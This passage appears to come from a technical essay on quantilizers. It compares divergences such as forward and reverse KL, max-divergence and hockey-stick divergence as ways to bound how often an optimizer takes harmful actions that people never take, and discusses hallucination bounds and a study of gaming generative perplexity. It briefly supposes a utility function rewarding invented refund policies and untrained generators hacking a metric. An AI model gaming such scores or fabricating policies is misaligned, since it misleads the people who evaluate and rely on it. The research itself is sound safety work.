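Adding one half performs very well here by the usual standard for log loss. When observations greatly outnumber possible actions, the lowest expected forward KL that any rule can guarantee for every distribution is about (K − 1)/(2n). *Doubly-Competitive Distribution Estimation* credits Braess and Sauer (2004) with a variant of adding three quarters that achieves it. In the example, this guarantee is 0.0050 nats, the same as the actual forward KL from adding one half. For adding one, Mourtada cites a guarantee of ln[1 + (K − 1)/(n + 1)], which is 0.00995 nats here, and the actual forward KL is 0.0099. A rule can therefore come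 close to the best guarantee for log loss while giving half a percent of its probability to actions that nobody takes.

Some rules adjust the smoothing to the data. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025) gives a rule that adds nothing to the counts of common actions and at least one to the counts of rare ones, so the unused actions still get 0.98 percent of the probability. Mourtada reasons that real distributions often have a few frequent outcomes and many rare ones. His rule adds to each count the number of different actions observed divided by K. This is 0.01 in the example, so the unused actions get only 0.0099 percent.

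Held-out data would quickly favour the lighter smoothing. The log loss on each choice among the 100 used actions is 0.0048 nats lower with 0.01 than with one half. After about 620 such choices, the difference in log-likelihood reaches 3 nats, so the data are 20 times as probable under the lighter smoothing. This comparison is easy because the two models differ in a single number, whereas a neural network has no single number that controls the probability of all the actions people never take.

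### Smoothing under other losses

Other losses lead to different amounts of smoothing. For squared error the best amount follows from the variance of each count, np(i)[1 − p(i)], and the bias that γ introduces. Adding these up over all actions gives an expected squared error of

[n − Kγ² + (K²γ² − n) Σ p(i)²]/(n + Kγ)².

At γ = √n/K, the term with p disappears and the error is the same for every distribution. Less smoothing increases the error when all actions are equally likely, and more smoothing increases it when people always take the same action, so this value of γ gives the smallest worst-case error. In the example, γ is 0.1, a fifth of one half.

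In *On Learning Distributions from their Samples*, Kamath, Orlitsky and colleagues (2015) determined the best possible approximation for squared error and derived tight bounds for absolute error and chi-squared divergence. They noted that the best possible approximation had previously been known only for KL divergence, and that the rule for that loss was ad hoc and poorly understood.

Smoothing isn't necessary for some measures. Van der Hoeven and colleagues report that raw frequencies achieve the best rate for total variation distance, Hellinger distance and reverse KL divergence. None of these becomes infinite when a learner gives zero probability to something people do. Reverse KL would be infinite if the learner gave probability to an action people never take, but raw frequencies give such an action zero probability because it can't appear in the data.

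| Amount added to each count | Probability of the 9,900 unused actions | Their share of output at α = 0.005, if they rank highest | Increase in expected log loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw frequencies) | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 (Mourtada's rule) | 0.0099% | 2% | 0.00015 |
| 0.1 (best guarantee for squared error) | 0.099% | 20% | 0.0010 |
| 0.5 | 0.49% | 98.5% | 0.0050 |
| 1 | 0.98% | 100% | 0.0099 |

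Raw frequencies have the lowest log loss in the table because every action people use appears thousands of times in the data. Van der Hoeven and colleagues prove that raw frequencies do well under log loss whenever no possible action is too rare. With 100 possible actions, a million observations and a 5 percent chance of failure, each action would need a probability of at least one in 4,100. Van der Hoeven and colleagues also point out that a learner cannot observe whether this condition holds.

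Requiring a guarantee to hold with higher probability can also increase the smoothing. If the guarantee may fail with probability q, Mourtada's best rule adds the larger of 1 and ln(1/q)/K to each count. If there are two outcomes, acting in A or outside it, and a million observed choices all fall outside A, adding 1 to each count gives A a probability of about one in a million. When q is one in a million, the rule adds 6.9 to each count and gives A a probability of about seven in a million.

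### A language with known probabilities

Smoothing of this kind is useless for whole texts. With a billion possible actions and the same million observations, adding one half to each count would give 99.8 percent of the probability to unused actions, and there are vastly more than a billion possible replies. Yet a model of text must give a lot of probability to text that wasn't in its training data. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) estimated how often new sequences of tokens turn up in a collection of web pages. For sequences of three or more tokens, the chance that the next one was new remained significant even after ten million sequences.

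A neural language model assigns probability to unseen text by generalizing from similar text. Its softmax function still gives every token a positive probability, unless a developer sets the unlikely ones to zero. The question is how much of its probability for unseen text goes to text that people would write.

The true probabilities of sentences in a human language are unknown, so LeBrun and colleagues created an artificial language whose probabilities they could calculate. They trained a model with OpenAI's GPT-2 medium design from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from the web. They defined the language as whatever this model produced, with a setting that made likely tokens somewhat likelier. They then trained new models on a million sentences from the language, using GPT-2 designs and an LSTM, an older type of network. For each of 500,000 fresh sentences, they compared the new model's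 probability with the true one.

The new models underestimated the probability of most of the fresh sentences, and the underestimate was worse for rarer sentences. Some underestimation is unavoidable, because a positive forward KL divergence means that the model underestimates such sentences on average. How the error depended on rarity is therefore more informative than the underestimation itself. By about the fifth pass through the data, GPT-2 medium gave almost exactly the right probability to training sentences, rare or common, but it still underestimated the fresh ones.

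With more training data, the underestimation shrank at first and then levelled off without disappearing. LeBrun and colleagues trained models on 30 million sentences, in 60 rounds of 500,000 new ones. GPT-2 medium then had a mean perplexity of 21.6 on fresh sentences, compared with 25.4 after training on a million.

The researchers looked for the missing probability in garbled sentences, because it had not gone to common ones. They made 30 random edits in succession to each test sentence, each time swapping two tokens or deleting, inserting or replacing one. This produced 15 million garbled sequences, which they scored with the GPT-2 medium model trained on 30 million sentences. The model's probabilities were about right for sequences with a few edits and too high for those with more. Among sequences with the same low true probability, the model gave too little probability to real sentences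 and too much to heavily edited ones. It also overestimated the probability of random strings of tokens.

Such errors were larger on long sentences than adding up the average error per token would predict. Models also did worse on languages with lower entropy. If the same is true of human actions, a model may be less accurate for help-desk staff who follow a script than for staff who improvise.

LeBrun and colleagues say they don't know how much their artificial language differs from a natural one, and that it probably has less structure. They expected their task to be easier than modelling human text, since most of their models were of the same type as the one that defined the language. They also note that random edits may sometimes produce a good sentence. The experiment dates from 2022 and used small models (the smallest had about 110 million parameters), so its numbers don't apply to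 current systems.

It also measured ratios for individual sequences, which don't give the total excess mass. A sequence with a true probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ and a model probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ is overestimated by a factor of ten billion, but this matters only if an enormous number of other sequences are like it. Sampling from the trained model and scoring those samples would have given the total. Case one, in which people never take an action in A, could not occur because the model that defined the language gave every sequence a nonzero probability.

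### Facts that appear once

A language model's false statement can also be an example of excess probability. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove that some models must produce such statements at a certain rate even if trained on error-free data. They assume that each training document is an independent draw and contains at most one fact. The facts are arbitrary, such as who had what for lunch, so the truth of a new statement can't be inferred from the data. On average, all the statements missing from the data are equally likely to be true.

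Their argument uses the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which is the share of observations that occur exactly once. In the example with 100 used actions, each occurs about 10,000 times, so the estimate is zero and half a percent for unused actions is far too much. Lunches are different. If a fifth of the facts in the data appear only once, about a fifth of new documents will contain a fact that is not in the data. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often statements really occur, gives about that much probability to statements it hasn't seen. It can't tell the true ones from the false, and there are far more false ones, so they get nearly all of it. With a probability of at least 99 percent over training sets,

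rate of false statements ≥ F − miscalibration − 300R − 7/√n,

where F is the share of facts that appear once, R is the number of true facts divided by the number of possible false ones, and n is the number of documents.

When all human documents are true, the rate of false statements is the excess mass in case one. This rate can be much larger than a thousandth, and it then has a large effect on log loss. Suppose the unseen facts are birthdays, and the model divides each person's probability equally among 365 dates. If unseen birthdays make up a fifth of human documents, the expected log loss rises by 0.2 × ln 365, or 1.2 nats per document. But a tester who doesn't know the entropy could easily mistake this increase for unpredictability in what people write, because the model lacks the information to avoid it.

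The bound is weak for small excesses. The term 7/√n is larger than 0.001 until the data contain 49 million documents, so with fewer documents the bound can't establish an excess of 0.001 where F is also about 0.001.

Kalai and Vempala also say that their result does not make false statements inevitable. Training after the initial stage can reduce them but worsen calibration. There is no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear several times in the training data, or on systematic facts such as sums. Models do invent references to articles, even though references to most real articles presumably appear many times in the data, and they suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause.

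### Validity as a yes-or-no question

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to other invalid outputs, including those caused by a poor model rather than by missing facts. They compare generating valid text with recognizing it. Let V be the set of valid outputs and E the set of plausible errors, and suppose that human text contains no errors. In the recognition test, half the examples are human text and half are errors drawn uniformly from E. A language model classifies an output as valid if it gives that output a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in E.

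Let w be the share of test items that the model classifies wrongly. Let c be the difference between the model's total probability for the accepted outputs and their true total. Then

p̂(E) ≥ 2w − |V|/|E| − c.

The bound follows in five steps.

1. Each half of the test has equal weight, so 2w is the share of human examples rejected plus the share of errors accepted.
2. Every accepted error has a model probability above 1/|E|. The share of errors accepted is therefore at most the model's total probability for those errors.
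3. The share of human examples rejected is the true probability of all rejected outputs, which exceeds the model's probability for them by at most c.
4. Each valid output among those rejected has a model probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they have at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the model's probability for rejected outputs belongs to errors.
5. Adding these gives 2w ≤ p̂(E) + |V|/|E| + c.

If a birthday is missing from the data, the model cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Its error rate on the recognition test is then close to one half, and almost everything it generates about that birthday must be wrong. If the model can recognize errors, as it usually can with misspellings, the bound requires it to generate few or none. A forbidden refund may well be easy to recognize, in which case the theorem gives no reason to expect excess probability on it but doesn't rule it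 out.

The bound depends on c being small. Log loss pushes c towards zero, because rescaling the probabilities of all accepted outputs by a common factor can lower the loss whenever their total is wrong. But the push is weak when the error is small. If the accepted outputs have about half the probability, a c of 0.001 raises log loss by only two millionths of a nat, but is enough to cancel a lower bound of 0.001.

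The recognition test also gives every possible error the same weight. If there are a million errors and a utility function would rank 100 of them at the top, accepting all 100 adds only 0.0001 to the bound. A quantilizer with α = 0.0001 could still draw all of its output from errors whose total probability is 0.0001.

Some models never produce invalid outputs. Kalai and colleagues mention one that always outputs "I don't know" and another that repeats a random training example, but neither models human text well. In another branch of theory, an algorithm receives valid sentences one at a time and must produce new ones. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, note that if the possible languages form a countable collection, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors. They show that for some larger collections errors must continue forever, although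 their share of the output can approach zero. These algorithms have an easier task than a model that imitates human text, because they need to produce valid sentences but don't need to give each one the right probability.

Kalai and colleagues cite other proofs that, for many classes of languages, a model that generalizes must either produce invalid text or leave out some valid text. In *Spurious samples in deep generative models*, Kégl, Cherti and Kazakçı (2018) found a similar trade-off in an experiment with images. They trained 187 autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, on handwritten digits, then tested which new digits and which mathematical symbols each network could rebuild. The first network to rebuild 99.5 percent of the digits also rebuilt about 30 percent of the symbols. The first to reject 95 percent of the symbols rebuilt only about 60 percent of the digits.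 The network with the best compromise rebuilt 95 percent of the digits and 10 percent of the symbols. This is only indirect evidence about log loss, since the networks learned by minimizing squared error and the test did not measure probabilities.

### Excess on high-scoring actions

The garbled sequences that LeBrun and colleagues studied would usually rank too low for a quantilizer to select them. Fluent false statements are more worrying because they could reach the top quantile much more easily. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward guessing, since a correct answer gets a point and an admission of ignorance gets nothing. A utility function that predicts customer satisfaction could have a similar bias and rank an invented refund policy above a reply that says the employee doesn't know.

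Neither LeBrun and colleagues' measurements nor the two bounds establish how much of the excess probability ranks in the top quantile. The total excess is a poor substitute, since only the part in that quantile matters. At α = 0.001, an excess of 0.1 percent that falls entirely in the top quantile is ten times as dangerous as an excess of 10 percent with only a thousandth of it there.

Researchers could measure the excess probability directly in an artificial language. They could draw a million samples from the trained model, rank them with a utility function, and compare the model's probabilities with the true ones for the top thousand. But another neural network generates such a language, and harmful actions aren't rarer in its output because of the harm they cause. The measurement could therefore miss high-scoring actions that people avoid because they are harmful.

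## Divergences that respond to overestimates

Some divergences between the model and the human distribution, unlike forward KL, are infinite if the model gives any probability to an action people never take. A quantilizer's chance of taking an action in A, Q(A), is at most p̂(A)/α, so any divergence that limits p̂(A) also limits Q(A). The divergences differ in how tight this limit is and whether it tightens for actions that people take more rarely.

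Most of them are f-divergences. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, use this general form. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0, apply it to the ratio of model probability to human probability, and average over human actions:

Σ p(a) f(p̂(a)/p(a)).

The ratio is undefined for actions that people never take. By convention, these actions contribute to the divergence their total model probability times the limit of f(t)/t as t grows, and this limit determines the result in case one. Reverse KL divergence uses f(t) = t ln t, so f(t)/t is ln t, which grows without bound. Forward KL uses −ln t or, equivalently, t − 1 − ln t, and the limit for the second form is 1.

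| Measure of p̂ against p | f(t) | Limit of f(t)/t | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | t − 1 − ln t | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.00095 |
| Total variation distance | t − 1 if positive, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Hockey-stick divergence, γ = 10 | t − 10 if positive, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.00091 |
| Reverse KL | t ln t | infinite | infinite | 0.0037 |
| Chi-squared divergence | (t − 1)² | infinite | infinite | 0.10 |
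| Max-divergence | (not an average) | | infinite | 4.6 |

Total variation distance here equals the excess mass, though Sason and Verdú use a version twice as large. Chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative error over human actions. Max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is ln 101 in case two. The hockey-stick divergence counts only overestimates by more than a factor of γ.

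Reverse KL, which averages ln(p̂/p) over the model's own samples, does little to expose the contamination in case two, where it is 0.0037 nats, less than four times the forward KL. A thousandth of the model's samples come from A and contribute 4.6 nats each, but the rest contribute about −0.001 nats each. In case one, reverse KL is infinite, but this doesn't show how large the excess is, because it would also be infinite for an excess of one in a trillion.

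### From a divergence to a share of the output

If people never act in A, p̂(A) is at most the forward KL, so

Q(A) ≤ KL(p‖p̂)/α.

To keep never-taken actions below 1 percent of the output at α = 0.001, it is enough for the forward KL to be at most 0.00001 nats. A similar bound covers actions that people take occasionally. The charge that forward KL makes for a set A is at least p̂(A) − p(A) − p(A) ln[p̂(A)/p(A)], and ln r is never more than r/e, so

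p̂(A) ≤ 1.6 [KL(p‖p̂) + p(A)].

If the forward KL is 0.00001 nats and the human probabilities are those of case two, A can make up at most 3.2 percent of the output, compared with 1 percent for a perfect model. Forward KL would therefore be adequate to certify a model as safe if anyone knew its value to that precision.

Total variation gives the simplest bound:

Q(A) ≤ [p(A) + TV]/α.

Pinsker's inequality says that total variation is at most √(KL/2), with KL in nats, but this is much looser than the direct bound for never-taken actions. Guaranteeing a total variation of at most 0.00001 through Pinsker's inequality requires a forward KL of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, which is 50,000 times stricter than the direct bound requires. No general inequality bounds KL in terms of total variation, because, as Sason and Verdú note, two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation while their KL divergence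 is arbitrarily large. Case one is an example if KL runs from the model to people.

For reverse KL, swapping the roles in the charge gives

p̂(A) {ln[p̂(A)/p(A)] − 1} ≤ KL(p̂‖p).

For chi-squared divergence, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

p̂(A) ≤ p(A) + √[χ² p(A)].

Both bounds tighten as p(A) shrinks, and if the divergence is finite, both require the model to give zero probability to actions people never take. Max-divergence gives the strongest bound, p̂(A) ≤ exp(D∞) p(A), which shrinks in proportion to p(A).

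To see how much these differences matter, suppose a designer knows only that one measure has its value from case two. The table gives the largest share of the output that a very rare set of actions could then make up, at α = 0.001.

| What the designer knows | People act in the set once in ten million choices | Once in a billion choices |
|---|---|---|
| The model is perfect | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Total variation is 0.0010 | 100% | 100% |
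| Forward KL is 0.00095 | 95% | 95% |
| Reverse KL is 0.0037 | 49% | 31% |
| Chi-squared is 0.10 | 10% | 1% |
| Max-divergence is 4.6 | 1% | 0.01% |

Total variation and forward KL hardly depend on how rare the overestimated actions are. Both values would be possible even if the whole excess of a thousandth were on a single action that people take once in a billion choices, which would be a millionfold overestimate. The max-divergence value rules this out because it means that the model overestimates no action's probability by more than a factor of 101.

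A very small total variation therefore limits how often the quantilizer does something people almost never do, but it doesn't limit the hidden cost.

### Why max-divergence fits a quantilizer

Max-divergence belongs to a family named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. For an order k other than 1, the Rényi divergence of the model from people is

D_k(p̂‖p) = [1/(k − 1)] ln Σ p̂(a)^k p(a)^(1−k).

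The Rényi divergence of p̂ from p approaches KL(p̂‖p) as the order approaches 1. At order 2 it is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, and as the order grows it approaches the max-divergence. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that it never decreases as the order rises. Higher orders give more weight to the largest ratios p̂/p, even if those ratios rarely occur. In case two, the divergence is 0.0037 at order 1, 0.095 at order 2, 3.8 at order 10 and 4.6 in the limit.

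Taylor proved that quantilizers are optimal under the cap Q(a) ≤ b(a)/α. This cap is equivalent to the max-divergence limit D∞(Q‖b) ≤ ln(1/α), so quantilizing is also the best strategy under that limit.

An exact quantilizer has the same Rényi divergence from its base distribution at every order. van Erven and Harremoës show in their first example that restricting a distribution to a set of probability α and rescaling it gives a divergence of −ln α, which is 6.9 nats at α = 0.001. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) contains a matching lower bound for policies that produce only top-scoring responses. If those responses have probability m under the base policy, the Rényi divergence is at least −ln m.

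The order matters a great deal for optimizers that aren't quantilizers. Suppose the best action has a base probability of one in a million, and the optimizer may diverge from the base distribution by up to 6.9 nats.

| Divergence limited to 6.9 nats | Largest probability of the best action | Times its base probability |
|---|---|---|
| KL (order 1) | 55% | 550,000 |
| Order 2 | 3.2% | 32,000 |
| Max-divergence | 0.1% | 1,000 |

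A KL limit allows a few very large probability ratios because it averages their logarithms. If the best action does enormous hidden harm, a KL-limited optimizer could therefore cause 550 times as much of that harm as a quantilizer with the same KL divergence.

Max-divergence also obeys a triangle inequality, which KL lacks. For each action, Q(a)/p(a) is the product of Q(a)/p̂(a) and p̂(a)/p(a), and the largest product cannot exceed the product of the two largest ratios. Taking logarithms,

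D∞(Q‖p) ≤ D∞(Q‖p̂) + D∞(p̂‖p) ≤ ln(1/α) + D∞(p̂‖p).

A designer can therefore bound the quantilizer's distance from human behavior by adding two numbers, one for the quantilizer and one for the model. By the same reasoning, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most exp[D∞(p̂‖p)]/α times the average cost of human actions, for any cost function.

Other fields use max-divergence when they need a worst-case guarantee. According to van Erven and Harremoës, statisticians who study data compression call it the worst-case regret, because it measures the most extra bits that a code built for the wrong distribution can use on any one outcome. Differential privacy limits how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any one entry in its data. As *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains, it does this by limiting the max-divergence between the output distributions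 for any two data sets that differ in a single entry.

### One negligible action

Max-divergence doesn't measure how much probability the model misplaces. Suppose a model is perfect except that it gives a probability of 10⁻³⁰ to an action people never take. Its max-divergence is infinite, as in case one, even though a quantilizer with α = 0.001 would take that action at most once in 10²⁷ decisions.

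Practically every language model is in this position, because softmax gives every reply a nonzero probability, including replies that people would never write. A developer therefore could not use max-divergence to tell a better model from a worse one, or to check whether a new version had improved.

The measure is also hard to keep small for long outputs, even where all the ratios are finite. If the model overestimates the probability of every token in some 1,000-token reply by only 1 percent, it overestimates the probability of the whole reply by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. A reply with so many errors in the same direction may be extremely rare, but the maximum does not depend on how rare it is.

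A guarantee that holds for every cost function has to be this strict, but most designers would accept a limit on the worst possible cost if it let them ignore an action with a probability of 10⁻³⁰.

### The hockey-stick divergence

The hockey-stick divergence has two parts: a ratio γ that the designer is willing to tolerate, and the probability left over after allowing for it:

E_γ(p̂‖p) = max over sets S of [p̂(S) − γ p(S)].

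The set that achieves the maximum contains every action that the model overestimates by more than a factor of γ. The hockey-stick divergence is named for the graph of its function f, which is flat up to γ and then rises in a straight line. At γ = 1, the divergence equals the total variation distance. It never increases as γ grows, and *Non-Linear Strong Data-Processing for Quantum Hockey-Stick Divergences* (2025) notes that it is zero once γ reaches exp(D∞), where D∞ is the max-divergence.

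The next table compares the two cases with a third model, whose only error is a probability of 63.1 percent instead of 63 percent for the routine human choice.

| Model | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 10 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine choice slightly too likely | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Case two | 0.001 | 0.00099 | 0.00091 | 0.00001 |
| Case one | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

All three models have the same total variation. At γ = 2, the hockey-stick divergence is zero for the harmless model and almost equal to the total variation for the two dangerous ones. If a model's only fault is that it gives an action a probability of 10⁻³⁰, its hockey-stick divergence is at most 10⁻³⁰.

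By definition p̂(A) is at most γp(A) + E_γ for every set A, so

Q(A) ≤ [γ p(A) + E_γ(p̂‖p)]/α.

The designer may choose whichever γ gives the lowest limit. There is a corresponding bound on cost. Split each model probability into a part no larger than γp(a) and a remainder. The remainders add up to E_γ, so if no action costs more than M,

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/α) [γ Σ p(a)c(a) + E_γ M].

The costs are again 1 unit for the average human action and at most 10,000 for any action, with α = 0.001. For a model with a hockey-stick divergence of 0.00001 at γ = 2, the expected cost is at most 1,000 × (2 + 0.1), or 2,100, compared with 11,000 for case one. The limit M is needed only for the remainder, the part of the model's output that human behaviour is least informative about.

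The hockey-stick divergence has a triangle inequality as well, which *Quantum Rényi and f-divergences from integral representations* (2023) lists among its properties. For a quantilizer it takes a simple form. Since Q(S) is never more than p̂(S)/α,

Q(S) − (γ/α) p(S) ≤ [p̂(S) − γp(S)]/α,

and therefore E_(γ/α)(Q‖p) ≤ E_γ(p̂‖p)/α. In words, the quantilizer multiplies both the tolerated ratio and the leftover probability by 1/α. With γ = 2 and a leftover of 0.00001, a quantilizer with α = 0.001 stays within 2,000 times the human probabilities except for at most 1 percent of its output.

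Privacy researchers made the same compromise. The relaxed definition of differential privacy lets a small probability fall outside the limit on ratios, which is equivalent to limiting the hockey-stick divergence. Somebody then has to choose that probability as well as the limit on ratios. Even 0.00001 would be far too large for a quantilizer with α = 0.00001.

### What each divergence does with large ratios

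The hockey-stick curve also explains why forward KL responds so weakly. Sason and Verdú prove that two curves, one for overestimates and one for underestimates, determine every f-divergence whose function f is smooth enough, and *Hockey stick f-divergences* (2026) contains a similar decomposition. For KL, *Layer Cake Representations for Quantum Divergences* (2025) gives

KL(p‖p̂) = ∫ [E_γ(p‖p̂)/γ + E_γ(p̂‖p)/γ²] dγ,

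where γ runs from 1 to infinity. The first term collects the underestimates, with weight 1/γ, and the second the overestimates, with weight 1/γ².

In case one, E_γ(p̂‖p) is 0.001 at every γ, and the second term integrates to 0.001 nats. Half of that comes from γ between 1 and 2, and only 1 percent from γ above 100. Overestimation therefore increases forward KL, but by nearly the same amount whether the factor is 100 or infinite.

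Reverse KL swaps the two weights, so overestimates get weight 1/γ, which falls too slowly for the integral to be finite in case one. Chi-squared divergence gives overestimates a constant weight, so in case two, values of γ near 50 count as much as values near 1. Any other weighted average would still combine many small overestimates with a few large ones, while the curve shows them separately.

### Coverage and its mirror image

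Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure for language models that also keeps the size of a ratio separate from the probability involved, but it concerns underestimates. Their coverage profile is the share of human responses whose probability the model underestimates by a factor of N or more:

Cov_N = the probability, for a response drawn from people, that p/p̂ ≥ N.

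They prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. If people give a correct answer fairly often but the model almost never does, N samples are unlikely to include one, and no amount of ranking can help. Forward KL is the average of ln(p/p̂) over human responses, while the coverage profile describes how that logarithm is distributed. The two are related by

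Cov_N ≤ KL(p‖p̂)/ln(N/e).

In experiments on a graph reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that forward KL improved steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse. A model with lower cross-entropy could therefore have worse best-of-N performance, and for large N the coverage profile predicted that performance better than cross-entropy did. Forward KL also grew in proportion to output length, while coverage at the end of training did not depend on length.

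Forward KL can be infinite even when the coverage profile is small. Suppose people facing a yes-or-no choice say yes once in 10,000 times, but never in the training data. The maximum-likelihood model then gives yes zero probability, which makes forward KL infinite. The coverage profile is only 0.0001 for every N, because people say yes that rarely.

Their main theorem is that maximum-likelihood training can produce good coverage even when forward KL is still large. The proof works because each human response whose probability the model underestimates by a factor of N lowers the model's log-likelihood by ln N compared with the true distribution, so a model with many such underestimates can't have the highest likelihood. The theorem assumes that the true distribution is among the models that training can choose from.

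The contaminated model is almost perfect by this measure. In both cases, Cov_N is zero for any N above 1.002 because the model's only large error is an overestimate.

Swapping the two distributions produces a profile of overestimation:

Over_N = the probability, for an action drawn from the model, that p̂/p ≥ N.

In case one, Over_N is 0.001 for every N. In case two, it is 0.00101 up to N = 100 and zero above 101. Actions that the model overestimates by a factor of N or more can make up at most Over_N/α of a quantilizer's output, and every other action stays below N/α times its human probability. Over_N is perhaps the easiest measure for a designer to interpret. It is also close to the hockey-stick divergence, since E_N ≤ Over_N and Over_2N ≤ 2E_N. Unlike the hockey-stick divergence, it counts an action's full model probability without subtracting the tolerated part.

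The bound on coverage carries over if KL changes direction too: Over_N is at most KL(p̂‖p)/ln(N/e). In case two, with N = 100, this gives 0.00102, very close to the true value. But training minimizes forward KL, for which the corresponding bound is

Over_N ≤ KL(p‖p̂)/[1 − (1 + ln N)/N].

The denominator in the bound on Over_N approaches 1 as N grows. With a forward KL of 0.001 nats, Cov_N is at most 0.00028 at N = 100 and 0.00008 at N = 1,000,000, while the bound on Over_N only falls from 0.00106 to 0.001. So a low forward KL rules out extreme underestimates more firmly than moderate ones, but it rules out extreme overestimates almost no more firmly than moderate ones.

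The main theorem doesn't carry over at all. Its proof requires human data to contain the responses that the model gets wrong, but an action that the model overestimates a hundredfold appears in human data a hundred times less often than the model predicts. The optimistic results on coverage therefore apply only to what a model can produce and are not evidence about what it wrongly includes.

### Measuring a model and restraining an optimizer

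A divergence can measure the error of p̂ relative to p, which no longer changes after training, or it can limit how far an optimizer moves from p̂. The same divergence may suit the first use but be dangerous for the second, and total variation is the clearest example.

Under a limit on total variation, an optimizer raises the probability of the highest-utility actions only, which is Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues. For a single choice, the proof is short:

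1. Suppose the optimizer gives some action more probability than the base policy does, although a better action is available.
2. Move a small probability ε from that action to the better one. Expected utility rises.
3. The first action was above its base probability, so removing ε from it brings the two distributions closer by ε. Adding ε to the better action moves them apart by at most ε.
4. The new policy is therefore within the limit and has higher expected utility, so the original policy wasn't the best one available.

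If the base policy is the true human distribution and the limit is 0.01, the optimizer moves 1 percent of probability from the replies with the lowest utility to the reply with the highest. If people write that reply once in a billion times, it becomes ten million times as likely. If they never write it, the optimizer still sends it to one customer in 100. The hidden harm therefore has no bound, even though the base policy has no errors.

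A quantilizer's total variation distance from its base distribution is 1 − α, which is 0.999 at α = 0.001. A limit of 0.01 on this distance would rule out any quantilizer with α below 0.99, even though it has a cost guarantee, and would allow the optimizer, which has no such guarantee.

Cohen and colleagues are therefore right to prefer KL for restraining an optimizer, but that doesn't make total variation a bad measure of a model's error. The bound [p(A) + TV]/α already assumes that all of the error lies on the actions the utility function ranks highest, so it holds whatever caused the error. The bound works because the quantilizer can raise each action's probability by at most a factor of 1/α. At α = 0.001, a total variation of 0.00001 between model and people would keep actions people never take to at most 1 percent of the output, though it would not limit the harm those actions could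 do.

Similarly, forward KL is a reasonable measure of a model's error, if one could learn its value, but it would make no sense as a limit on a quantilizer. KL(p̂‖Q) is infinite whenever the quantilizer never takes an action the model sometimes takes, and a quantilizer with α = 0.001 gives zero probability to nearly everything people do.

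## Estimating those divergences from samples

One in 1,000 of the contaminated model's samples belongs to A, so a tester who draws 3,000 samples has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example of the model's error. Reverse KL, the hockey-stick divergence and the overestimation profile are all averages over the model's own samples, and a language model can compute the probability p̂(a) it gave each sample. But all three also require p(a), the probability that a person would have taken the same action, which nobody knows.

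Human reviewers can recognize a reply that no employee would write only if something in its text reveals this, and they must read about 1,000 replies for each one from A. Importance sampling draws rare outputs more often and then reweights them. This makes it less work to estimate the model's probability for a set that somebody has already named, but it doesn't make the human probability easier to estimate.

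### Scoring samples with a second model

A common substitute for p(a) is the probability that a second language model, the scorer, gives to the sample. Generative perplexity is the exponential of the scorer's average log loss per token on text from the model under test. It is the standard measure for diffusion language models, which refine all parts of a text in parallel and usually can't compute the probability of their own output. If R(a) is the scorer's probability, the average log loss per text is

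−Σ p̂(a) ln R(a) = H(p̂) + KL(p̂‖R).

The KL term's direction makes it sensitive to overestimates. But a model can also improve its score by lowering H(p̂), that is, by writing less varied text. A model that always outputs the scorer's most probable text gets the best possible score.

In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) built four text generators that involve no training. One repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency. Its generative perplexity is 19.6, compared with 17.1 for human web text and 19.3 for the best-scoring trained diffusion model. Researchers often report the variety of tokens within each text as a safeguard, but this generator scores higher than human text on that measure even though it produces the same output every time.

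Subtracting the entropy H(p̂) leaves only KL(p̂‖R), but Franca and Tong give two reasons why this doesn't solve the problem. Even with a perfect scorer, the result would not penalize a model for leaving out whole kinds of human text. The entropy is also impossible to estimate from samples alone without strong assumptions. Nearly every text in a set of 1,024 long texts is unique, so the obvious estimate is about ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, whether the model can write a few thousand different texts or billions.

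They also tried subtracting the sum of the entropies at each token position, which is easier to estimate than H(p̂). This sum exceeds H(p̂) by an amount that measures how strongly the positions depend on one another, so a generator can improve its adjusted score by adding dependence. One of the untrained generators picks common tokens at random for the first half of a text and copies them into the second half. Its adjusted score is better than that of every trained diffusion model in the comparison.

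Neither of the two reasons matters much for a quantilizer that uses an ordinary language model. Its designer is looking for overestimates, not omissions, and the model's log-probabilities are available, so the average of ln p̂(a) − ln R(a) over its samples estimates KL(p̂‖R) directly. But the designer needs KL(p̂‖p), and the scorer R differs from p. Suppose R gives A a probability of 0.0001, ten times the true value in case two. The estimate is then 0.0014 nats instead of the true 0.0037. If R overestimates A as much as the model does, which is plausible when both learned from similar data, the estimate is zero.

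Generative perplexity may even improve. A polite reply that grants a forbidden refund is easy for a scoring model to predict, and if its log loss is below the average for human replies, adding it to the model's output lowers the perplexity. It is better to use the second model to list the samples whose probabilities under the two models differ most, and have people read those.

### Entropy calibration

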